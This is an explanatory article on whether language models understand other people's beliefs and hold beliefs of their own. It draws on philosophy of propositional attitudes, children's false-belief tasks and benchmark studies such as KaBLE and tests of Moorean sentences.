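# Whether language models understand beliefs and have beliefs of their own

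## What separates a belief from stored information

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. A chatbot asked for the capital of Australia will answer Canberra, but it is harder to say whether the model believes this. A printed atlas contains the same fact and nobody thinks it has beliefs, while a schoolchild who has learned the fact does believe it. Language models are hard to classify because they store far more facts than any atlas but also hold conversations, give reasons and, when developers connect them to other software, book flights.

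Language models talk about what other people believe. If a user writes, "I believe the capital of Australia is Sydney," the model has to distinguish which city is the capital from which city the user thinks it is. Philosophers and psychologists developed most of the tools for making this distinction long before language models existed.

### How sentences about belief behave

Belief is one of the mental states that philosophers call propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it will rain, and a person can believe it, know it, hope for it or doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives "Jill believes that Jack broke his crown" as a typical report of a belief. The sentence consists of a person's name, an attitude verb and a clause that expresses the proposition.

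A report of a belief can be true even when the belief is false. "Mary believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia" can be true although the capital is Canberra, and checking it requires finding out what Mary believes. The verb "know" works differently. A person can know something only if it is true, so nobody can know that Sydney is the capital. Linguists call such verbs factive. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) presents a large test of language models built around this contrast. In one template, a speaker says "I believe that p" and then asks whether he or she believes that p. The right answer is yes, whether or not p is true. In another, the speaker says "I know that p" and asks whether p is true. When p is false, the test sets no right answer, because the speaker has claimed to know something that nobody could know.

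People also use "I believe" as a hedge. The user who writes "I believe it is Sydney" both reports a state of mind and tentatively suggests Sydney as the answer. "Actually, it's Canberra" is a fair reply to the suggestion, but it doesn't make the report of belief false.

The other peculiarity is that replacing one name with another for the same person can seem to change whether a belief report is true. Lois Lane, the reporter in the Superman comics, admires Superman and thinks little of her colleague Clark Kent, not knowing that they are the same man. Because they are, "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" must be both true or both false. Yet "Lois believes that Superman is strong" seems true, and "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" seems false.

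In 1892, the German logician Gottlob Frege raised the puzzle of why swapping two names for the same person can seem to change whether a belief report is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument that the swap does change it. The argument assumes that anyone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. Lois accepts "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong." If the names could be swapped without changing the truth of the report, she would believe both that Clark Kent is strong and that he is not, which is a contradiction. Yet she has made no mistake in reasoning; she just doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent. Frege concluded that a name inside a belief report stands for the believer's way of representing the man, rather than the man himself. Philosophers still dispute this. Some deny that the swap changes the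 truth of the report, and Saul Kripke located the fault in the practice of reporting beliefs itself. But the name under which Lois is thinking of him still matters for predicting what she will do.

How the city is described also matters to the user in the Australian example. "Canberra" and "the capital of Australia" refer to the same city, but the user who wants to fly to the capital does not, in the ordinary sense, want to fly to Canberra. The user would complain if a travel agent booked Canberra without saying so.

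Neither peculiarity distinguishes beliefs from stored information. An old atlas can be wrong, and a card index that files Superman under "strong" and Clark Kent under "weak" reproduces Lois's predicament without believing anything. But the entries don't guide any action by the atlas or the index, whereas a schoolchild who believes that Canberra is the capital will look for it on the map, correct a friend and board the right train on a school trip. Philosophers disagree about exactly what must be added to information to make it a belief, but most of them think it depends on what the information does.

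### Sally, Anne and a chimpanzee called Sarah

Modern research on how to tell from the outside whether a creature understands belief began with apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody observes such states directly and because one can use them to predict behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched thirty-second videotapes of a man struggling to reach bananas that, for example, hung overhead or lay outside his cage. The trainer froze the tape on its last five seconds, gave her two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and left the room while she chose. She was right on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on one problem, in which the man had to lift cement blocks out of a box before he could move it.

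Premack and Woodruff favored the explanation that Sarah thought the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They also considered that she might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or choosing what she would have done in his place. According to teaching material from the Open University, several philosophers argued similarly that Sarah could have solved the banana problem for herself and picked the photograph that matched her solution, without considering what the man was thinking.

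Someone can correctly predict what a person will do without considering that person's beliefs. Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, was among the commentators who identified this problem, and *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) explains it most plainly. Suppose an observer knows there is chocolate in a basket and watches somebody hunt for food. The observer may expect the person to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there. This prediction is correct but involves no thought about the person's mind. A record of the world and a record of people's beliefs yield different predictions only when somebody believes something false. When people's beliefs are true, a correct prediction cannot show which record the observer used.

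Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, arrived at a similar design by different reasoning. He wanted experiments in which the experimenter could vary what the actor knows about the particular situation. For example, the experimenter could let the chimpanzee Sarah see somebody turn the key while the actor is not looking, or could sneak the box away behind a screen. An observer with the idea of belief could get such cases right by a short inference, but one without it would need dauntingly complicated rules about behaviour.

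Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the proposal into a test for children in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith simplified it in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985), and their version became standard. In it, Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for the chocolate when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the chocolate is there. Bloom and German report that four-year-olds tend to get this right, while younger children tend to point to the box. A false-belief task is any test built on this plan, in which the right answer depends on what a character wrongly believes.

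Passing the false-belief task is better evidence about a child's understanding of beliefs than failing it, because a child can fail for other reasons. The child has to follow a story with two characters, remember both hiding places and notice that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a similar task about an out-of-date photograph, in which nobody has a false belief, so their failure on the Sally task may have little to do with understanding minds. Bloom and German thought that success by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be an important finding, but that failure would be much less informative.

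Passing the Sally task doesn't show a full understanding of belief. *Mental files and belief* (Perner, Huemer and Leahy, 2015) describes an experiment in which children aged four to six see an ordinary eraser and a second eraser that is also a die. A puppet called Heinz sees both objects, but nobody tells him that the die is also an eraser. Children who can pass the Sally task say that Heinz doesn't know the die is an eraser, but when asked where he will look for an eraser, they choose at random between the two objects. They seem to understand that a belief can be false, but not yet that it depends on the description under which the believer thinks of a thing, as in the Lois Lane example. Rakoczy and colleagues dispute this interpretation. They found no such difficulty in a simpler version with a single object and attributed the original difficulty to memory load. Perner and colleagues then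 tested 51 children on a variant in which the puppet did learn that a ball was also a rattle. Children who had passed the false-belief task made mistakes again, this time by ignoring what the puppet had learned. A good score on stories like Sally's is therefore evidence of understanding that beliefs can be false, but researchers have to test separately for understanding that beliefs depend on descriptions.

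### Weights, context and activations

Applying any of this to a language model requires some idea of where a model could hold information. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains how these models work. A model is a network of simple units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. During training, an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but the contents of the context window change. The context window is the stretch of text the model can take in at one time, including the user's messages, the developer's instructions, any documents or search results, and the reply so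 far. As the model processes this text, each layer computes numbers called activations, and the final activations determine the probabilities for the next token. In the Australian example, the link between Australia and Canberra is in the weights, "I believe it is Sydney" is in the context, and the activations depend on both.

### Four things to ask about Canberra

Someone who says that the model "thinks" the capital is Canberra could mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

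1. What do the weights encode? Training has left the information that Canberra is the capital. It is stored content, which somebody can draw out with questions or decode from the activations, whether or not it guides anything the model does.
2. What does the model assert? Asked directly, it replies "Canberra."
3. What does it rely on when it acts? Told to book a trip to the capital, it books a flight to Canberra or to Sydney.
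4. What does it say the user believes? Here the right answer is "Sydney." This is an attributed belief: the model assigns it to the user.

When a user believes that Sydney is Australia's capital, a model that works well encodes Canberra in its weights, answers "Canberra", acts on that answer, and attributes the belief in Sydney to the user. Each of the last three can fail. A model whose weights encode Canberra can output "Sydney" because the user asked for wrong quiz options, or because people's rankings during training favoured agreeable answers. It can state the right capital and then, several steps into a booking, select flights to the wrong city. It can also reply, "You believe it is Canberra," replacing the user's belief with the stored fact. Millière and Buckner make a related point that activations may carry information that plays no part in producing the output, so finding it there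 does not establish that the model uses it.

The booking needs careful design. If the user says "I believe it is Sydney, book me a trip to the capital" and the model books Sydney, it may have lost track of the fact that the capital is Canberra, or it may have understood where this user wants to go. To test what the model itself relies on, the user needs an errand that can only be done in the real capital, such as delivering a document by hand to the Australian parliament. A flight to Sydney would then be a mistake however the request is read.

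A correct answer to the question about the user's belief may not show that the model understands that belief. Had the user written "I believe it is Canberra," the model could have answered correctly from its stored fact alone, the same problem as in the example of the observer and the chocolate. With "Sydney," the stored fact no longer gives the right answer, but the model can simply copy the word from the context. Nobody in Sally's story states what she believes, so the reader has to work it out from what she saw and what she missed, which is why researchers use stories as well as single sentences.

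### Two questions

The example raises two questions. Do language models understand the beliefs of others, including false ones? Does what a model stores, asserts or acts on amount to a belief of its own?

Understanding beliefs is different from having them. Suppose Sally leaves chocolate in a basket and someone moves it to a box while she is away. A short program that logs who was in the room at each event could report that Sally will look in the basket, but few people would say that the program believed anything. A three-year-old who says she will look in the box is wrong about Sally but still has a correct belief about where the chocolate is. Apes may also have beliefs without understanding false ones. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they understand what others want and whether others know something, but it is doubtful that they understand false beliefs.

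There is one serious reason to think the two questions are connected. Bennett and Dennett both wrote of beliefs about beliefs, and in those terms, understanding that the user believes it is Sydney means having a belief about the user. A model that understood beliefs in this full sense would have at least one belief. But false-belief tasks measure only a model's answers. They don't show whether the states behind those answers are beliefs about Sally or something more like the program's log, which is the same question as whether the model has beliefs of its own. People who accept the same test scores can therefore disagree completely about whether a model believes anything, and Millière and Buckner find philosophers at every point between calling the idea a category error and taking it literally.

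A model's failure to identify a user's belief doesn't show that the model lacks beliefs of its own. Suppose a user is wrong about Australia's capital, and the model tells them, "You believe it is Canberra." The model might still send every document for the parliament to Canberra, and its grasp of the correct answer may have caused it to misread the user.

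## Whether models separate what a speaker believes from what is true

The most direct test of whether a model keeps a belief apart from the facts states the belief in one sentence and asks about it in another. Suzgun and colleagues used this format for KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation), their benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. According to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, they began with 1,000 statements from ten subject areas, including history, mathematics and medicine. Half are true statements that the team verified in sources such as Britannica and NASA, and half are versions of those statements with key details changed to make them false. The team put each statement into 13 templates to make 13,000 questions, and a model answers each with "yes", "no" or "undeterminable".

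The best-known template is "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where the correct answer is yes whether or not p is true. The answer is also yes when the question is about a belief the prompt attributes to James or Mary, even if the prompt adds that Mary doesn't share James's belief. Other templates ask about p itself, as in "I believe that p. Is it true that p?" For these, "yes" counts as correct if p is true, and either "no" or "undeterminable" counts as correct if p is false.

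Suzgun and colleagues have published two sets of results. The October 2024 preprint covers 15 models. The version *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in November 2025 covers 24, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The two sets are easy to confuse because the public leaderboard names the 24 models but gives averages from the 15.

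### "I believe" and "James believes"

The preprint's 15 models confirmed a user's true belief 92.1% of the time on average, but a false one only 54.4% of the time. Dolan reports that in the published results, GPT-4o fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Random guessing among three answers would score about 33%, so R1 was consistently choosing an answer other than "yes" rather than guessing.

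Newer models were much better than older ones at spotting falsehoods, but only slightly better at acknowledging that a user believed one. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) divides 24 models into older and newer groups, split at the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. On plain questions about false statements, average accuracy was 71.5% for the older models and 91.5% for the newer ones. But the older models were 38.6% less likely to confirm a user's false belief than a true one, and the newer models were still 34.3% less likely.

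For newer models, the problem nearly disappears when the believer is "Mary" instead of "I". Their accuracy fell by 1.6% when a third person's belief was false, compared with 15.5% for older models. Dolan reports that newer models were 95% accurate on third persons' false beliefs and 62.6% accurate on the user's. Newer models can therefore report a false belief that a sentence has just stated, at least when it belongs to someone other than the user.

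A likely reason for the difference is that "I believe that p", unlike "Mary believes that p", can also be a hedged claim that p, and a helpful assistant corrects false claims. James Zou, the study's senior author, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If Zou tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains and then asks what fraction he believes they use, the model asks for context and explains that the 10% figure is a myth, without acknowledging his belief. According to Dolan, the researchers suspect that training for accuracy and helpfulness produced this tendency to correct.

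That explains the effect of the pronoun, but the answers are still wrong. A model could say, "Yes, you believe that, but it's a myth." In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School recommends registering the speaker's state of mind first and then checking the fact. A tutor who corrects a pupil's arithmetic without noticing what the pupil thinks will have trouble finding the source of the mistake.

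The test question is odd because people seldom state a belief and then ask whether they hold it, and a listener might well hear doubt in the question. Another template strengthens the doubt by asking, "Do I really believe that p?" With "really" added, the score of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6%, which Dolan reports as a possible sign of superficial pattern matching. But "really" changes the question in ordinary English, which is presumably why the scoring rules accept "undeterminable" as well as "yes" here. Llama's wrong answers must therefore mostly have been "no", and a user who has just stated a belief has given no grounds for that answer.

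Some press coverage reported the finding backwards. The summary at the top of Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* says all the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief". The publisher's release, printed on the same page, says the models corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief. Science Media Centre Spain's own summary also inaccurately says that the models had difficulty distinguishing true beliefs from false ones. The models did distinguish them, on a question where the difference should not have mattered. A reader who relied on either summary might ask developers for more fact-checking, which would probably make the problem worse.

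In February 2026 the same journal published a letter with a similar-sounding title, but it is about citation and authorship in scholarship and is not a rebuttal. In *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, Radu and Rocher (2026) argue that researchers who use model-written text must stay responsible for its claims and credit ideas to the people who had them.

### What the "know" questions can measure

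KaBLE also contains templates with the factive verb "know". In the preprint, models verified true statements more accurately after "I know that p" (92.1%) than without such a marker (85.7%). Suzgun and colleagues took this as a sign that models rely on verbal cues. The scores fit equally well with models responding as a competent listener would, since a speaker who claims to know something vouches for it more strongly than one who merely mentions it.

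The nested templates look more promising, but a high score on them is still poor evidence that a model has grasped factivity. "James knows that Mary knows that p" implies that Mary knows that p, which implies that p is true. A model that understands "know" can draw both inferences without any information about p. But KaBLE takes p from history, medicine and other subjects that models have read about, so when p is true, a model can answer "yes" from what it has learned about the subject and ignore James and Mary. False statements don't solve this problem, because the test sets no right answer for them. The scores can show that a model mishandles a true sentence.

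Dolan reports that when models explained their responses to a claim to know something false, they rarely pointed out that nobody can know a falsehood. Instead, they tried to check the statement or simply rejected it. On the nested questions, even models that answered correctly gave inconsistent reasons, sometimes using the principle that knowledge implies truth and sometimes dismissing what James and Mary knew as irrelevant. A cleaner test would use facts that no model could have stored, such as whether Mary's key is under the mat today, and compare "James knows that it is" with "James believes that it is". The verb does affect models' answers in stories about such private facts. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, found that "thinks" makes both people and models more likely to attribute a false belief.

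### Eighteen ways to state a belief

If models fail because they check facts when they should be reporting beliefs, the user's wording of the belief should matter. In August 2026, Nguyen and Salim tested this in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*. They kept KaBLE's 1,000 statements and its "Do I believe that p?" format but used 18 expressions, from "suppose" and "am certain" to "was told" and "seriously doubt". They ran the full set on ten open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families.

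With "believe," models were on average 28 points more accurate when the claim was true than when it was false. The average gap was 49 points for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember." With "seriously doubt," models were on average 14 points less accurate when the claim was true.

The reversal is good evidence for the fact-checking explanation. The correct answer to "I seriously doubt that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Do I seriously doubt it?" is yes. A model that judges whether the doubt is *justified* will say no, because Canberra is the capital. If the claim is false, the doubt is justified, so the same mistaken procedure gives the right answer. If false sentences were harder to process, models should have done worse on the false claims here too.

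Some of the 50-point gap for "vaguely remember", which is at the top of the range, may come from models treating the verb correctly. "Remember that" is normally factive, like "know". Someone who says, "I vaguely remember that Sydney is the capital," does not, strictly speaking, remember it, because the claim is false. KaBLE allows for this with "know", but Nguyen and Salim count only "yes" as correct for "vaguely remember". The 49-point gap for "am certain" can't be explained this way, since people are often certain of false things.

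The five largest models answered at least 73% of questions correctly, and usually over 90%, when the user claimed to be anywhere from 0% to 80% confident. When the user claimed 100% confidence, accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points depending on the model, while accuracy on true claims hardly changed. A figure like 60% plainly describes the user's state of mind, but claiming 100% confidence sounds more like stating a fact, which may prompt the models to check whether the claim is true.

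Accuracy varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. Nguyen and Salim report the following accuracies, in per cent, for the verb "believe". The last column gives accuracy after they added an instruction not to check facts. The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Belief true | Belief false | Belief false, checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
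| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 25 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99 | 91 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85 | 28 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92 | 35 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 85 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 96 |

Larger models do better within the Llama and Gemma families. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B doesn't follow this pattern, perhaps because it uses only about 3 billion of its weights for any one token. Newer models don't seem to do better, since Qwen 3.5 is the most recent of the three families and has the three widest gaps. Gemma 3 27B can acknowledge false beliefs and Qwen 3.5 9B mostly can't, so neither result should be generalized to all language models.

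### What the models wrote and where their attention went

Nguyen and Salim looked for the fact-checking directly in the reasoning that models wrote before answering. They used another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to sort 9,000 pieces of reasoning by their main strategy. Its labels matched theirs on 82.5% of 200 further examples that they labelled by hand. Checking the claim was the most common strategy, at 42.9%. In 28.6% of cases the models worked through the wording of the statement and affirmed it, and in 16.8% they just noted that the question repeated the statement. Most of the rest contained little reasoning.

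When a claim was false, answers that followed fact-checking were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for other answers. In one example of the error, the user "supposes" that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B first misdescribes the question, which is about what the user supposes, as one about whether the statement is true. It then correctly states that the pope was Urban II and that the Holy Land was under Muslim control, but wrongly answers no.

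A correlation like this can mislead, because some questions might both prompt checking and be hard for another reason. The researchers therefore ran the questions with an added sentence that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. Across "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", average accuracy on false claims was 48.3% with no added sentence. It was 37.2% when the models had to check facts, 56.8% when they could choose and 80.7% when they were told not to check.

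All three sentences tell the model to answer "about the user's stated belief", but they differ on whether it may check that belief. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points with the sentence that permits checking and fell by 11 with the one that requires it. Because the shared phrase had so little benefit in those two cases, most of the gain from the sentence that forbids checking must come from the ban, or from the sharper contrast it draws between reporting a belief and checking it.

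The researchers also tried to intervene inside the models. As a model generates each token, a mechanism called attention assigns each earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes to the computation. All ten models gave a user's false claim a larger share of attention on the questions they got wrong than on those they got right, though the difference was negligible in Llama 3.2 3B. The length of the claim did not explain this pattern.

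To find out whether the extra attention caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim weakened it. Attention starts as a raw score for each pair of tokens, which the model turns into weights that sum to one. They subtracted a constant from every score linking a token of the answer to a token of the claim. In Llama 3.1 8B the constant was 2, which cuts a weight to about a seventh before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The model's accuracy on the user's false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. Its accuracy on whether the same claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model hadn't merely become more likely to say yes.

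Of the other nine models, eight changed by about a point or less on average after the intervention, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse. So attention to the claim contributes to the error in one model and may be a by-product of it in the others. The intervention doesn't change what the model has already computed about the claim while reading the prompt, so a weak effect doesn't rule out fact-checking as a cause of the error.

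### Does "task confusion" rescue the models?

Nguyen and Salim call the problem task confusion, meaning that the model answers whether the claim is true when the user has asked about a belief. They conclude that models already have the ability to confirm beliefs and that a prompt can bring it out. In their best case, adding one sentence raised Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B's score on false beliefs from 33% to 96%, and one sentence can hardly have taught the model what a belief is. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) compare the models' errors to what psychologists call egocentric interference, in which a person's own knowledge intrudes on a judgement about what somebody else believes. Nobody takes such errors in adults as evidence that they lack the idea of a false belief.

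It is unclear how much ability the added sentence brings out, because every correct answer in this test is "yes" and every question repeats the statement before it. A program that compared the two strings and printed "yes" if they matched would score 100%. Nguyen and Salim shuffled the order of the options, which rules out a habit of choosing the letter A but not a habit of saying yes. They checked the attention experiment by asking whether the claim was true, but the experiment with instructions has no such check. They suggest adding questions like "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which would catch a model that always agrees.

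Some correct answers do seem to come from matching. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered a question about one false claim after reasoning that the question asks if the statement is true, "and the statement is already given as true!" It misread the question, as Gemma did with the Crusade, and reached the right answer only because it accepted the user's claim as true.

Telling models to check the claim before answering about the user's belief is the harder and more informative condition. The two tasks don't conflict, since a person can look up the First Crusade, find that the user has the wrong pope, and still report what the user believes. But on average, the ten models got nearly two thirds of the false cases wrong. Understanding that someone has a false belief means keeping track of both the fact and the belief without letting one replace the other. Forbidding models to check makes this easier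 because they don't have to consider the fact.

The diagnosis convincingly explains what goes wrong, but it shows only that models can repeat a stated belief when nothing competes with it. There is better evidence that the strongest models in the table, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, can separate what a speaker believes from what is true. They scored above 90% on false beliefs with no special instruction, and nothing in the prompt kept them from checking whether those beliefs were true.

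Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models, which companies offer only as a service. Wang and colleagues tested some in August 2026, using Mechanist, an AI research system that designs and runs experiments on other models. A typical item says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when in fact it is in New Jersey. The model then completes either "In reality, the final is held in" or "James thinks the final is held in". A tendency to say yes won't help a model with these items, although copying from the prompt will.

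GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored 99.6% or higher on the reality question, but 49.3%, 54.9% and 69.3% on the believer's view. These scores are far below the 95% that newer models in the published KaBLE study achieved on other people's false beliefs. First-person items can't easily explain the difference. If a third of the questions began with "I", as in Mechanist's main data, and GPT-5.4 failed all of them, it would still have had to fail about a quarter of the questions about James and Mary to score 49.3%.

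The format is the more likely cause. Wang and colleagues tested small open models by comparing the probabilities of two completions, and closed models with what they describe only as multiple-choice stress tests. Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights scored 99.8% on the believer's view, twice GPT-5.4's score. The gap probably reflects the two procedures more than the models. The three closed models also have newer successors, so it remains unclear how well the best current systems do on KaBLE's questions.

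### "It is raining, but I don't believe it is"

The KaBLE failures involve both a report of a belief and a claim about the world. In 1942, the English philosopher G. E. Moore raised a puzzle about a sentence that combines the two: "It is raining, but I don't believe it is." The sentence could easily be true, since it often rains without a given person believing so, yet nobody can sensibly say it. "It is raining, but Robin doesn't believe it is" and "It was raining, but I didn't believe it" are both fine to say.

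The usual solution is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. Someone who asserts that it is raining and adds "but I don't believe it" takes back what the first half of the sentence conveyed. The clash should therefore disappear when the speaker isn't asserting anything. An actor or a pupil reading aloud can say "It is raining" without claiming to believe it.

This gives a way to test whether a model connects what people say with what they believe. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, ran this test in October 2026 on 12 models: eleven open-weight models from the Qwen 3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Anthropic's closed Claude Haiku 5.5. They built sentences from 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed." Each proposition appeared in a Moorean sentence ("..., but I don't believe that"), a harmless one ("..., but that's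 okay") and a contradiction ("..., but it isn't"). They told each model that a person called Robin had sincerely made the statement, and asked whether it made sense.

Taken together, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least, the same order in which people rank them. The models might have memorised that sentences with the Moorean form are odd, so the researchers tested this by rewording the second half or putting other material in the middle. Acceptance did not rise in any family.

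They then moved the same sentence to a classroom, where a teacher asks pupils to read out the line on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed," and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Compared with the plain assertion, acceptance rose by an average of 53 points with reasoning switched on and 40 without. The classroom had a smaller effect on other sentences. Acceptance of harmless sentences rose by 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. When Robin said, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that," and "It's my turn" wasn't on the worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. The models evidently respond to the difference between asserting a line and reading it out.

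### Speakers and listeners

Zheng and colleagues wanted to know whether the models work this out by thinking about Robin. They used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical account of conversation in which a listener considers which situations would lead a speaker to choose particular words. It begins with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. A speaker then picks sentences that would help this listener identify the speaker's actual situation, and a more sophisticated listener infers the situation from the speaker's choice of sentence.

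The researchers worked through four situations. For each, the last three columns show whether the Moorean sentence is literally true and whether Robin could say it under each of two rival rules for assertion.

| Robin's situation | Gate | Evidence | Belief | Sentence true? | If assertion needs evidence | If assertion needs belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | closed | closed | closed | no | no | no |
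| Ignorant | closed | none | no view | yes | no | no |
| Torn | closed | closed | not closed | yes | yes | no |
| Reading aloud | open | open | not closed | no | yes | yes |

Robin might be torn, for example, when standing before a glass skywalk. Robin has seen the inspection results and watched others cross, and both indicate that it is safe. But it looks terrifying, and Robin cannot believe that it will hold. It then makes sense for Robin to say, "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is."

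Literal meaning alone gives the wrong predictions. Besides the Moorean sentence, Robin can say "The gate is closed," "The gate isn't closed" or "I don't know whether it's closed." The Moorean sentence is true when Robin is ignorant or torn, so a literal listener who hears it gives each of these situations a probability of one half. "I don't know" is also true in two situations, so it too gives the listener a one-in-two chance of picking the right one. "The gate is closed" is true in three, which lowers the chance to one in three. If truth were the only requirement, an ignorant Robin would choose among these three sentences in proportion to those chances, saying "The gate is closed" 25% of the time and each of the other two 37.5%. This speaker would often utter Moore's sentence in exactly the case that Moore found absurd, and would never say it when reading aloud, where it is false.

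Zheng and colleagues repair the model by letting the rules of the speech act decide what Robin may say. If the four situations are equally likely beforehand, the speaker's choice becomes

S(u | s) ∝ A(s, u) / n(u)

Here *u* is a sentence, *s* is a situation, and *n*(*u*) is the number of situations in which the sentence is literally true. *A*(*s*, *u*) is 1 if Robin may say the sentence in that situation and 0 otherwise. When reading aloud, Robin may say the printed line with or without the comment. The weights are 1/3 for the line alone and 1/2 for the Moorean sentence, which scale to 40% and 60%. If assertion requires evidence, a torn Robin may still say the Moorean sentence, but an ignorant Robin may not. A listener who reasons back from the sentence to the situation will then consider only the torn and the reading Robin, which is intuitively correct. If assertion requires belief, the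 listener will rule out the torn Robin as well.

The researchers then drew up 12 situations from the models' suggestions of why Robin might say such things. The models rated from 0 to 10 how likely Robin was to say each sentence in each situation. Separately, they rated how likely each situation was, given that Robin had said a particular sentence. The first ratings describe a model's idea of a speaker and the second describe its behaviour as a listener, so the two should be consistent.

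The models' answers as speakers and as listeners matched in every situation for only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting. As speakers, the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models mostly followed the belief rule. They had a torn Robin say, against the evidence, that the skywalk is not safe, instead of using the Moorean sentence. As listeners, most of the same models judged that a torn Robin might well have said the Moorean sentence. Depending on the family, models accepted as listeners between 2% and 34% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers. With reasoning switched on, the range rose to between 27% and 58%.

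Zheng and colleagues infer that models judge Moorean sentences by a learned rule about such sentences, not by reasoning from the speaker's state of mind. The mismatch alone is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The researchers treat a sentence as ruled out if the speaker's probability for it falls below a threshold of 4% to 15%, depending on the model. But a sentence can be unlikely in every situation and still point strongly to one of them. If Robin would say it 5% of the time when torn and 1% of the time in each of the other eleven situations, a listener reasoning correctly should put the probability that Robin is torn at 31%, almost four times an equal share. Some apparent mismatches could therefore be sound reasoning about unlikely remarks.

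The written reasoning supports the inference more directly. The researchers used a model to break 1,741 pieces of reasoning into steps. When Robin's remark came without context, 70% of the time the models cited Moore's paradox, or the principle that sincere assertion implies belief, and immediately concluded "no". When the context made the remark acceptable, models usually reached "yes" by reinterpreting it, for instance by taking the first half as a report of what was on the page. None argued from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what Robin was entitled to assert. In the skywalk case, Claude Haiku 5.5 invoked the rule every time and used it to reject the remark in about half of its answers, although the prompt explained why Robin was torn.

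Someone who has studied philosophy might also cite Moore and stop there, and that wouldn't show that they had never understood assertion. The models' sensitivity to reading aloud suggests that they use something more flexible than a list of bad sentences. As Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, written reasoning doesn't always match the computation that produced the answer. They did not ask people the speaker and listener questions, and people's ratings might not be perfectly consistent either.

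## What stories about false beliefs test

Stories like Sally's don't state what the character believes, so a model can't copy the answer the way it can from "James believes that p". Most research on whether machines understand minds has used false-belief stories of this kind, usually with OpenAI's GPT models, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers.

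### From dolls to paragraphs

Psychologists use dolls to act out Sally's story for children. Researchers give a language model a written paragraph and look at which words it produces next. In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported tests of several models with two kinds of story. In one, which follows Sally's plot, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. In the other, Sam finds a bag that she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate", and she can't see inside.

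*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) gives the figures for GPT-3.5, the best of Kosinski's models at the time. The model gave a probability of 100% to Sam seeing popcorn when she opened the bag. It gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% as the completion of "She believes that the bag is full of", and 82% as the completion of a passage about how delighted Sam was to find the bag and what she loves eating. The question about the open bag is a control. A model that had lost track of what was in the bag would fail it, and its answer about Sam's belief would then mean little.

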